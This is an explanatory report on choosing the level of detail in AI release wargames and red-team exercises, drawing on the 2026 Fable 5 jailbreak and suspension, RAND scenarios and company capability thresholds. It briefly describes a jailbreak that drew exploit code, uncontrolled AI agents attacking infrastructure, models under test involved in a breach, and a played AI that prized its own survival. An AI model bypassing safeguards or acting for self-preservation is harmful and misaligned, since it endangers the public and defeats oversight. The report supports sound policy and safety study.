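# Level of Detail in Wargames and Red-Team Exercises on Frontier AI Release and Misuse

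## Exercises on AI release decisions and what "level of abstraction" means

Governments, AI companies and research institutes run exercises in which people practise deciding what to do with an advanced AI model that somebody could misuse. Players can publish the model, limit it to certain users, withhold it, or change how closely the developer monitors its use. They work from a simplified picture of the model, the likely attackers and the consequences of each choice. The exercise's designers decide how simple that picture is, and players can only react to what it contains.

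A decision of the kind these exercises imitate took place in June 2026. On 9 June the AI company Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that resemble attempts to get help with a cyberattack. Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, and public access to Fable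 5 returned the next day.

The trigger was a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The company had an obvious interest in playing the finding down. An outside summary, the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, gives the same sequence of events but attributes the judgement that the jailbreak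 was "narrow" to Anthropic alone.

So the product was already in wide use, and officials had to judge how much it mattered based on evidence of one bypass. In a release exercise, participants take the role of those officials, or of Anthropic a week earlier.

### The range of choices

General release, as with Fable 5 on 9 June, opens a model to anyone who signs up. Trusted access limits it to users the developer has vetted. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against general release for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, because its capabilities had increased so much. It instead offered the model to selected partners through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers found them. R&D World (2026) counts roughly 50 partners, who used the model to flag more than 10,000 serious and previously unknown flaws; Mozilla alone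 fixed 271 in one version of the Firefox browser. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic said it wanted to deploy similar models widely once it had better safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) puts the wait for general release of such a model at less than three months.

A developer can also stagger a release, starting with a few users and widening access later. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 on 26 June, at the government's request. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says the company shared the identities of its first partners with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which the government approved each of around 20 launch partners. A designer who offers players "staggered release" as an option therefore has to decide whether the government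 team only learns who the customers are or can also reject them.

Complete withholding is harder to document because a company that trains a model and shows it to nobody leaves little public trace. Mythos Preview is a partial case, since Glasswing's partners got it but the public never did. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports another near case, in which OpenAI paused some development for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after two models under test had a part in a security breach at the AI platform Hugging Face.

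Monitoring changes what the developer can see without changing who can use the model. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, though it admits the policy reduces customers' goodwill. OpenAI reviews flagged accounts across many conversations, because a single request for help with a vulnerability may look the same whether it comes from an attacker or a defender.

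The remaining choice is to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run it on their own machines. Google released Gemma 4, Alibaba Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 this way within about three weeks in April 2026. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because every user reached it through services that Anthropic or its cloud partners ran. Once people have copies of the weights, no directive can withdraw the model, and the developer can no longer monitor its use.

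### What the US government can require

An exercise set in the United States also needs rules for the government team, and the real rules have been changing. On 2 June 2026, a week before Fable 5 appeared, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under it, agencies develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners jointly with the government. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Ten days after the signing, the government stopped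 Fable 5 through export controls, which are a separate legal power. A designer who based the government team's options on the order alone would have left out export controls.

Officials had finalised the voluntary tests by 3 August but did not say what the tests would measure or how results would be reported, according to Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The framework was still secret when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) on 10 September. On 29 September six companies signed an accord with the White House promising internal controls, internal safety teams, outside auditors and board oversight. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a step away from the June approach and towards what the president called "self-policing". In November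 the Commerce Department's testing centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the signatories' latest deadlines as 31 December 2026 for hiring an outside auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal controls.

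Pre-release testing by the US government therefore remained voluntary in early December 2026. A bill introduced on 10 November would require NSA review before deployment, for 30 days with a possible 30 more, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. For now, exercise designers without a security clearance cannot copy the government's threshold. They have to make one up, and where they set it will affect what the players do.

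### Wargames, tabletop exercises and red-team tests

A wargame is an exercise in which people make decisions in a simulated conflict or crisis and then face the consequences. A tabletop exercise consists mostly of discussion, with players in assigned roles responding to a scenario, usually over a few turns. In an exercise on AI release, the roles might include the developer's chief executive, a national security official, a rival company and the operator of a power grid. The players may be people who do such jobs, or researchers standing in for them.

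In each turn, the organisers describe the situation, the players confer and choose what to do, and the organisers announce what happens next. A turn can represent a day or a year. Organisers determine the outcome, a step called adjudication, by applying fixed rules, running a computer model, or asking experts to judge. A session is one complete run of the exercise with one group of players.

The Fable 5 episode would fit into three turns. In the first, the developer's team chooses how to release the model. In the second, news of the Amazon report arrives and the government's team decides whether to act. In the third, the adjudicators have to say what the restriction did: whether attackers had been using the bypass, what defenders could not repair while the model was off, and where the customers went. They also have to say what would have happened if the government had let the model run, which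 nobody had to do in the real episode, and the players learn from their answer whether they chose well.

In a red-team test, people or AI agents attack a real model to find out what harm it would make possible. Anthropic says that before Fable 5's launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for automated attacks on GPT-5.6. These tests produce the kind of evidence that players in a tabletop exercise decide how to act on.

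A release exercise can present that evidence in the briefing before the first turn, as news during the game, or in adjudication, for instance as the chance that a simulated attacker succeeds. In each case, somebody has to shorten it. They could summarize the Amazon report for players as "researchers have bypassed the model's safeguards" or as "researchers bypassed the safeguards and got help that much weaker models also give". By Anthropic's account both summaries are true, but a government team would probably respond to them differently.

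Some ways of shortening a test result lose less information than others. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has proposed scoring every jailbreak on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could learn of it. Four scores still fit on a card, though less easily than a plain yes or no, and test results often don't come as a yes or no. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. "Could not rule out" is awkward to brief, but changing it to "can" or "cannot" gives the players a different decision from the one the companies faced.

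### Level of abstraction, resolution and fidelity

An exercise's level of abstraction is the set of choices about which features of reality it includes and how finely it represents them. Booth (2023) describes a game's realism in nearly the same terms in *Optimizing Contextual Realism*, a presentation from Sandia National Laboratories. Booth adds that nobody should aim for complete realism. Reality is too complex to model fully and sometimes too dangerous to reproduce, and unnecessary detail distracts players from the question the game is meant to address.

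*Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, by the political scientists Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues, illustrates the two ends of the scale from abstract to concrete with "a nuclear weapon" and "North Korea's Hwasong-14 intercontinental ballistic missile". For AI, the abstract end might be "a model that is good at hacking", and the concrete end "Claude Fable 5, with the classifiers it had on 12 June".

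Making an exercise more concrete raises its resolution, which is how finely it represents a feature. It does not necessarily raise its fidelity, which is how closely the representation agrees with the real thing in the respects that matter. Suppose a scenario about the June directive includes the time of the government's letter to the minute, the price of the model, a breakdown of customers by country and a page of benchmark scores. In this scenario, the company obeys by blocking its foreign customers, while Americans keep their access. Despite its detail, the scenario gets an important fact wrong, because the real company could not tell who was foreign and had to cut off everybody. The single sentence "any restriction by nationality will shut the model down for all users" has far lower resolution but higher fidelity. Players given the detailed scenario would also think it was more precise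 than it was, while those given the single sentence would know it was only a rough guide.

Brutger and colleagues divide abstraction into three dimensions: whether the organisers present the situation as hypothetical or real, whether the actors are real or invented, and how much context surrounds the fact under study. For actors, experimenters have used Donald Trump and Barack Obama, made-up states such as "Malaguay" and "Westria", and plain "Country A". Brutger and colleagues also separate the amount of context from its format and content, since some details are filler and others are "charged", meaning that they may push people towards an answer. In a release exercise, the location of the company's headquarters is probably filler, while a rival's plan to launch in two weeks is charged. Context had the strongest effect of the three in their experiments, but those were surveys without teams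 or turns, so the finding is only suggestive for group exercises.

The three dimensions come from research in which people mostly read a short text and answer questions about it. Exercises on AI release have elements that these surveys lack, and at least three more dimensions matter.

The first of these is the description of the AI model, which can be a label such as "High" on a company's danger scale or an account of separate abilities and safeguards. Another is the list of options. If players can only release or withhold the model, no session can end the way GPT-5.6's launch or Project Glasswing did. A third is the model of consequences, which adjudicators use to turn choices into outcomes. If it includes the attacks that a release makes possible but omits the flaws that defenders find with the same AI model, the organisers' design will make restriction produce the better outcome in every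 session.

Brutger and colleagues argue that abstracting in an experiment means taking a theoretical position on which features are primary and which are secondary. This applies even more strongly to these exercises. A feature can be secondary for one decision and primary for the next. For example, a scenario might describe Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together as "a model with expert hacking ability". That is enough detail for players deciding how heavily to guard the weights against theft, because the two products share one underlying model and the classifiers are separate systems that a thief could leave behind. The same description would badly mislead players deciding who may use the model, because the safeguards are what separate the public version from the version for a few vetted defenders.

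Whether an exercise needs to include rival models also depends on the question it asks. An exercise about which official phones which company in the first six hours after a jailbreak report can leave them out without losing anything. If the organisers use the same scenario to ask whether pulling the model makes anyone safer, the players need to know that an attacker could get the same help from a model still on sale.

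## Choosing how much detail the question needs

Someone needs to write down the decision the exercise should inform before a designer can sensibly choose whether to include rival models, benchmark scores or customers' nationalities. A question like "Should this company sell its new model to everyone in March, or only to vetted security firms until June?" rules out most of the details a scenario writer would be tempted to add, whereas "How should governments handle dangerous AI?" is too broad to rule out any.

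### From the decision to a short list of facts

The next step is to decide what the exercise is for, because exploring a problem, teaching people about it and testing a hypothesis need different kinds of detail.

Exploratory exercises suit designers who don't yet know what matters. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of exercises that the research organisation RAND runs on crises involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. The RAND team started by asking what players would try to work out during the crisis, what capabilities they would wish they had, and what plans they would want already written. Players can answer these questions without knowing much about the AI, but they need to be able to raise things the designers never thought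 of, which a fixed menu of moves would prevent.

The designer of a teaching exercise already knows the lesson and keeps the facts that produce it. If the lesson is that trusted access gives defenders time to repair software before attackers get the same model, the scenario needs a rate of repair, a date for general release, and hardly any politics. Rehearsals are similar. HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* reported that in 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gathered more than 50 experts from government and industry for four hours to practise responding to a security incident in an AI system. The agency was writing a playbook for such incidents, so the exercise had to get the procedures for sharing information right, but it could have used almost any AI system.

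To test a hypothesis, designers vary one or two facts and keep everything else the same. *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) describes a game of this kind on cyber conflict, which Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano ran with more than 250 players. Each player received one of four briefing packets, which varied whether the crisis included a cyberattack and whether the player could respond with one. A release exercise could copy this design by varying whether the packet mentions a rival model that anyone can download and whether it offers trusted access as an option.

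Once the purpose is clear, the designer keeps only the facts that could change the decision. To test a fact, the designer can write down the two most different values it could plausibly have and ask whether a sensible player would decide differently depending on which was true. For the March-or-June decision, it matters a great deal whether attackers can already get the same help from another model, whether the company can withdraw its own model after launch, and whether security firms need two weeks or a year to repair the flaws the model finds. The number of chips that trained the model wouldn't affect the decision, so the designer leaves it out. The company's finances are a harder case, because they are irrelevant if it can comfortably wait until June but decisive if waiting would bankrupt it. The designer should either include a sentence on money or tell players that money isn't a constraint.

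This check relies on the designer's guess about what would sway a player, which may be wrong in an exploratory exercise. RAND keeps an expert in the room who briefs the players and answers their questions. The briefing can then stay short, and the designers learn from the questions which facts they should have included. But groups that ask different questions end up with different information. Anyone testing a hypothesis should write the answers beforehand and give them to every group, whether or not it asks.

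### The wargamer's trilemma

Even if every fact on a list matters, the list can still be too long to use in a game. Reddie and colleagues explain this as a trilemma, in which pursuing any one of three goals tends to weaken the other two. Designers want analytical usefulness, meaning that the organisers can tell which cause produced which choice. They also want a realistic context, so that players behave as they would in the real situation, and players who are engaged enough to think before they act.

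The International Crisis Wargame goes furthest towards analytical usefulness. It studies how cyberattacks on nuclear command systems affect the chance of nuclear war. Expert players spend three hours as the security cabinet of an invented country, while the organisers vary selected features of the crisis between groups. The adversary follows a script, and nothing the players do in one round changes the next. Teams otherwise face the same situation, so they are easy to compare. However, because decisions have no consequences, Reddie and colleagues think players may stop caring about them.

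Island Intercept prioritises engagement. Players represent the United States and China in a crisis over Taiwan, choose from cards that give each cyber operation a cost and a likelihood of success, and can win or lose. An umpire rolls dice to advance the game. This gives players a reason to care, but they may also caricature the US or Chinese government, and the numbers on the cards may lead them to decisions that no real official would recognise.

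Records of actual events are at the extreme of realism, and they contain so much incidental detail that it is hard to tell what caused what. A game that tried to match that level of detail would be unplayable. Reddie and colleagues imagine a player who has to decide on national cyber strategy and also choose the rations, uniforms and camp layout of thousands of troops.

Cutting detail doesn't always remove its influence. In SIGNAL, a nuclear game that members of the same team worked on, players treated the large country at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, although the map had no such labels. In a release exercise with an invented "safety-focused company in San Francisco", players will probably guess which real company the designers have in mind and bring their opinions of it into the game. Mixing traits from several real companies would make guessing harder.

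Reddie and colleagues support the trilemma with examples, placing each game on their diagram by judgement rather than measurement, and they call the model a simplification. The three aims don't always conflict, since a well-drawn map can help players concentrate without spoiling the comparison between groups. Reddie and colleagues' most practical point is that the more options players have, the more sessions it takes to show that a difference between groups isn't due to chance. An organiser who can book only six groups of officials has to choose between a realistic range of options and a statistical comparison.

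### How existing exercises are built

FlowGPT, developed by RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila, is the publicly documented exercise closest to a misuse crisis of the Fable 5 kind. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals are using a fictional advanced model, also called FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks, and its developer has the government's funding and public backing.

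FlowGPT follows a RAND format called "The Day After", in which players confront a crisis written in advance. RAND used the format for studies of nuclear proliferation before applying it to attacks on information systems, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*. RAND's series on AGI, Infinite Potential, uses the same format for several scenarios. In Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, had players respond to a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, China stirs up American anger about AI and then attacks AI infrastructure. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights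 from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, started with a Chinese plan to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months.

Intelligence Rising covers years of AI development instead of a single crisis. Players run states and AI companies that are racing each other. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games, over which the designers moved from free-form play towards fixed rules. The *Intelligence Rising* page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) lists five versions for different audiences, including an educational board game. Fixed rules let different facilitators run the same game, but they limit it to outcomes the designers provided for.

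The AI Futures Project, which published the forecast *AI 2027*, built the other. The exercise begins in January 2028 with an AI that codes as well as its company's best engineers, according to *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event page for the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance. One player represents the AIs. In *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk*, Adler describes playing that role in a session where the AI's abilities grew on the forecast's schedule and a dice roll decided its values. Adler's AI valued its own survival above the good of humanity. Adler admits that a real superintelligence would have made better plans, which limits how realistic any exercise can be when a person plays one.

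| Exercise | Purpose | Players | Length and sessions | How the AI is described | Options | Adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowGPT: Shamir and colleagues | Help officials engage with AI risks | 15 to 20 senior officials a session, as a cabinet | Two turns; 3 sessions | A fictional model that criminals exploit, then an open rival of equal ability | Discussion; ideas ranged from restricting access to simulated attacks on infrastructure | Pre-written second turn |
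| Robot Insurgency: Smith and colleagues | Find missing knowledge, capabilities and plans | 11 to 14 officials and analysts a session, as US security chiefs | Two hours, two turns; 4 sessions | Uncontrolled agents with unknown motives | Proposals from imaginary staff, which players discuss | Pre-written second turn |
| Viral Uplift: Shenk and colleagues | The same, for biological misuse | 119 officials, analysts and specialists in all | Two hours in the series format; 10 sessions | Models that can generate new viruses | Restricting models or pursuing particular attackers, among others | Pre-written crisis |
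| Societal Warfare: RAND | The same, for unrest over AI | Former officials, academics, law students and RAND staff | Two hours; 7 sessions | A cause of public anger and a target of attack | Diplomatic, economic and cyber responses | Pre-written escalation |
| Two Moonshots: Predd and colleagues | The same, for a race to AGI | Participants advising the US president | Two turns; 6 sessions | A system that its maker claims is AGI | Proposals from imaginary staff, which players discuss | Pre-written second turn |
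| Intelligence Rising: Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Let decision-makers test their assumptions | Teams as states and AI companies | Varies by version; 43 games | Abilities that develop gradually | Free-form at first, later set by rules | Facilitators at first, later mostly rules |
| AI Futures exercise: Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance | Play out the most plausible future | About a dozen in Adler's session, as governments, a company, the public and AIs | Three to four hours in 30-minute turns; repeated with different groups | As good as top engineers, then rapidly better | Whatever the actor would realistically do | Facilitator, with dice for uncertain outcomes |

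AI companies run their own exercises, but little is public about how. Axios reported on 9 October 2026 that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through the public and political revolt that might follow an AI catastrophe (reprinted by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot “the day after”*, 2026). They thought the most likely trigger was a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that teams discuss a range of scenarios and said the company doesn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* retells the Axios report and doesn't independently confirm it. Much of the planning concerns how to educate members of Congress. A scenario for that purpose needs to portray both the disaster and Congress believably, but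 it needs hardly any detail about which model caused the damage.

None of these exercises centres on a release decision. The FlowGPT crisis begins after criminals have obtained the model, and the Viral Uplift crisis begins after a virus has started spreading. Players in Intelligence Rising or the AI Futures exercise may decide what a company deploys, but only as one move in a race that lasts years. A designer who wants to study release decisions can reuse these exercises' formats but few of their results.

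### What players can learn from a coarse model

In FlowGPT's first turn, the government has some leverage because it funded the developer and can press the company to restrict access, although doing so means admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a national asset. The second turn removes that leverage by introducing an open-weight competitor with equal capabilities and few safeguards, which criminals would switch to if FlowGPT were restricted.

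One result was that participants had no agreed threshold for calling an AI incident a national crisis, and spent time debating what they faced instead of responding. A crude scenario can support that finding because it only needs to present a plausible emergency. The officials taking part knew how their government works, so they supplied the institutional detail that the scenario lacked. Whether FlowGPT writes better attack code than some other model makes little difference to the finding.

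The finding that officials depended on the developer's account of the risk is slightly weaker. Officials said they had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves, but the scenario's writers also decided what evidence they would see. The finding holds for a country to the extent that it lacks a technical body able to test such a model, and senior officials are in a good position to know whether it does.

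The sessions could not show whether the developer should have released FlowGPT. To judge that, players would need an estimate of uplift, the increase in an attacker's chance of success, speed or scale from using the model. They would also need to know how much the model helped defenders and how long it would have taken for an equivalent to appear. The designers settled the timing of an equivalent when they gave the rival equal capabilities. Withholding FlowGPT gains a week if an equal open model appears a week later, or a year in which to repair software if the best open model is a year behind. Players in the second turn can react to the rival, but they cannot find out which case applies.

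For the same reason, the loss of leverage is a premise of the exercise, not a finding. Officials in all three countries raised the same main issues, but all three groups played the same scenario. Their agreement on topics the scenario raised is weaker evidence than agreement on something it never mentioned.

The same caution applies to RAND's AGI series. In Robot Insurgency, all four groups discussed who was responsible for the attack and called for better ways to find out, which was almost inevitable because the organisers had withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn. The players' views on how to respond were less predictable. They wanted to mobilise against China if it was behind the attack, but wanted its rapid cooperation if rogue agents were, and they couldn't do both. They also found measures worth taking in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might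 have compromised. The designers could learn this without knowing how capable rogue agents would be.

Viral Uplift players ranked biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to build. Such a system would help against a dangerous virus from any source, so the recommendation should largely hold even if the scenario portrayed AI inaccurately. The players also had to judge whether it was better to restrict AI models or to go after particular attackers, and those judgments are only as reliable as the scenario's assumption about uplift.

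Some of RAND's conclusions go further than its games can support. The Societal Warfare report says players found that hostile propaganda succeeds because its audience already distrusts government and AI companies, not because it is convincing. The players were standing in for senior US officials, and no members of the public took part, so the players could not observe what the public believed. Their view is a reasonable opinion from informed people, but the games are not evidence for it.

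FlowGPT would need only a few changes to inform a release decision. The organisers could start the story a month before launch and offer trusted access as an option. They could also give players an estimate of what criminals could do with and without the model, and replace the equally capable rival with a range of dates by which one might appear. Players still wouldn't need benchmark tables.

### Signs that the level of detail is wrong

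The most common sign of too little detail is that players spend their time arguing about what the model can do. In Two Moonshots, players had to judge whether technical claims were true, including an American company's claim to have reached AGI. Real officials would also have trouble judging such claims, so that argument belongs in the exercise. But players also disagreed about what "AGI" meant, and their definitions affected how much time they thought the government had. Players who recommended different policies may therefore have disagreed only about the meaning of the term. A few sentences on which jobs the system could do, at what cost and with how much supervision, would have made it clear which disagreements were about policy. They might also have hidden a confusion that could arise in a real crisis.

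Before adding a detail, the designer should ask whether the real decision-maker would know it. If a real chief executive would know how many customers the model has, the designer should give the player that number, because guessing it wastes session time. If nobody would know whether attackers had found a way round the safeguards, the designer should leave that uncertain and tell players that the uncertainty is deliberate.

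Another sign of missing detail is that the facilitator keeps having to invent the same fact. If every group asks whether the company can block users by country, the briefing should include the answer.

Too much detail is harder to notice than too little because players seldom complain about it, so the organisers have to look for it in the notes. RAND's notetakers in the Societal Warfare games used a standard template, and a release exercise could add a column for the facts players cite for each decision. After several sessions, the designer can identify details that nobody has cited. Those details may still sway players who never mention them, so it is worth running a session without them before removing them for good.

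Whether designers should revise a scenario between sessions depends on the purpose of the exercise. Smith and colleagues made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario and its courses of action after each run to sharpen the discussion, which is good practice for exploration. In a hypothesis test, such changes would spoil the comparison because nobody could tell whether the players or the scenario had caused a difference in results. Designers running a test should therefore fix problems in trial sessions and then keep the scenario unchanged.

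### The case for light exercises

RAND deliberately kept its AGI exercises light. A session takes two hours, requires no preparation from players, and needs only ten people, so the team could run one of the exercises, Robot Insurgency, four times in two months with different people each time.

Repeating an exploratory exercise is valuable because groups notice different things. Only two of the four Robot Insurgency groups discussed how the public would react, and only one pointed out that the rogue agents would probably have compromised global telecommunications, which most of the other groups' plans for coordination relied on. If RAND had put all its effort into a single elaborate session, it would probably have missed the telecommunications problem.

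The players were varied but not necessarily representative. Of the 50 people in the four sessions, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in the last session. In the third, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. If players in the third and last sessions had made different choices from each other, the cause could have been their seniority, the changes to the scenario or chance. RAND found many of its officials through their work on AI or through recommendations from experts and other invitees, which probably left out people who think the subject is overblown. Even ten sessions are too few to estimate how often officials in general would make a given choice.

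Time is a tighter limit. Two hours among 12 players comes to ten minutes each, before subtracting the briefings. That is enough to say that the government needs a way to shut down infected machines, but not to negotiate trusted access, where players have to agree on who vets the customers, what the government may see and when access widens. Players also don't learn whether they chose well. In Robot Insurgency, they face the same spreading agents in the second turn whether they recommended disconnecting data centres in the first or recommended nothing.

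Given these limits, light exercises are a good first step but a poor basis for a release decision. Smith and colleagues plan to use theirs in roughly this way. Players in four sessions wished they could identify the attacker quickly, so RAND may give later groups that ability to see whether it helps. A release exercise could similarly start with a few two-hour sessions to find out which facts officials ask for, followed by longer ones that supply those facts and let the players' first decision change what happens next.

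## Describing the AI model: capability tiers or detailed profiles

Organisers can describe the AI model to players with a capability tier, which is a coarse label such as "Critical", or with a capability profile, which lists the model's abilities separately with a measurement or estimate for each. A tier takes up one line of a briefing, while a profile can run to several pages, and reading it in a two-hour session leaves players less time to make decisions.

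### How companies sort their models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability tiers, "High" and "Critical". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by an organisation that tests AI models, gives the definitions. High abilities significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, while Critical ones create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if nobody plans to release it. OpenAI rates biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement separately, so a model can be Critical in one and below High in another.

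This version of the framework dates from April 2025. It was still in use in October 2026, when GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheap new model, received a Critical rating for cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). OpenAI had promised a revision two months earlier in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

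Anthropic initially used capability tiers but has mostly abandoned them. Its 2023 policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which at first described both models and the safeguards they needed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, instead has four thresholds. A model crosses one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and another if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The other two cover AI systems in a position to carry out catastrophic sabotage and systems that can automate research, especially AI research. Anthropic now uses "ASL" only for safeguards it already has in place, and said in 2025 that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A scenario about "an ASL-4 model" therefore relies on a category that Anthropic never fully defined and no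 longer uses for planning.

None of the four thresholds covers cyberattacks, so a designer recreating the Fable 5 episode could not use them to describe the danger that worried the government.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In version 3.0 of its framework, which METR compared with other frameworks, each level is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in some foreseeable way. The company has separate levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend).

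Exercise designers borrow these labels because they are short and many players already know them. The labels also carry duties for developers. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High and Critical as thresholds that "map to specific operational commitments". Some duties are now legal. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they set and assess their thresholds. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, to meet both sets of requirements.

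An exercise on whether a company would follow its own procedures should describe the model by its tier, because the company's staff would act on the tier. When OpenAI decided on 7 August 2026 that its model Astra might be Critical, it began requiring monitoring whenever anyone used Astra with tools. Organisers could give players the same label and ask who has to do what by Monday, without showing them any test scores.

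Designers need to check the duties attached to each tier as carefully as the tier labels. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready for the next level. The 2026 policy promises a delay only in certain circumstances, such as when there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an AI that can automate AI research. A designer who copied the 2023 rules would give the company team a broader obligation than the real company now has.

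### When a tier means "we could not rule it out"

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, the stricter of the two sets it had defined in detail. These protections are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer clearly rule it out, as it had for every earlier model, so it applied the protections as a precaution. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, kept the weaker ASL-2 protections.

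Doubt was enough because a rule Anthropic had adopted in October 2024 required the protections unless the company could show that a model was far enough from a threshold. Anthropic (2026) described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

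OpenAI went through something similar with Astra. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that the model did meet the threshold. Between those dates, it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it gathered evidence and strengthened its safeguards.

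If the briefing gives only the label "Critical", players can't tell which of these situations they are in. A team that takes the label as settled might withhold the model indefinitely, while one that knows the testers are unsure might wait three weeks for better evidence, as OpenAI did.

A judgment that a model is below a threshold can be just as uncertain. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold then in force for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's sabotage risks.

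### What else the label leaves out

A tier label also leaves out who would benefit from the model and what they could do without it. The companies' definitions include some of this information, as the biological and chemical thresholds below show, but a designer who shortens the definition to a label omits it.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What they could do | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
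| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic technical background | Create known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the AI works alone | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a known or new one without human help | Not specified |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain known weapons and use them | Not specified |
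| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Develop new weapons without a world-leading specialist | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | People with low to medium resources | Cause additional harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |

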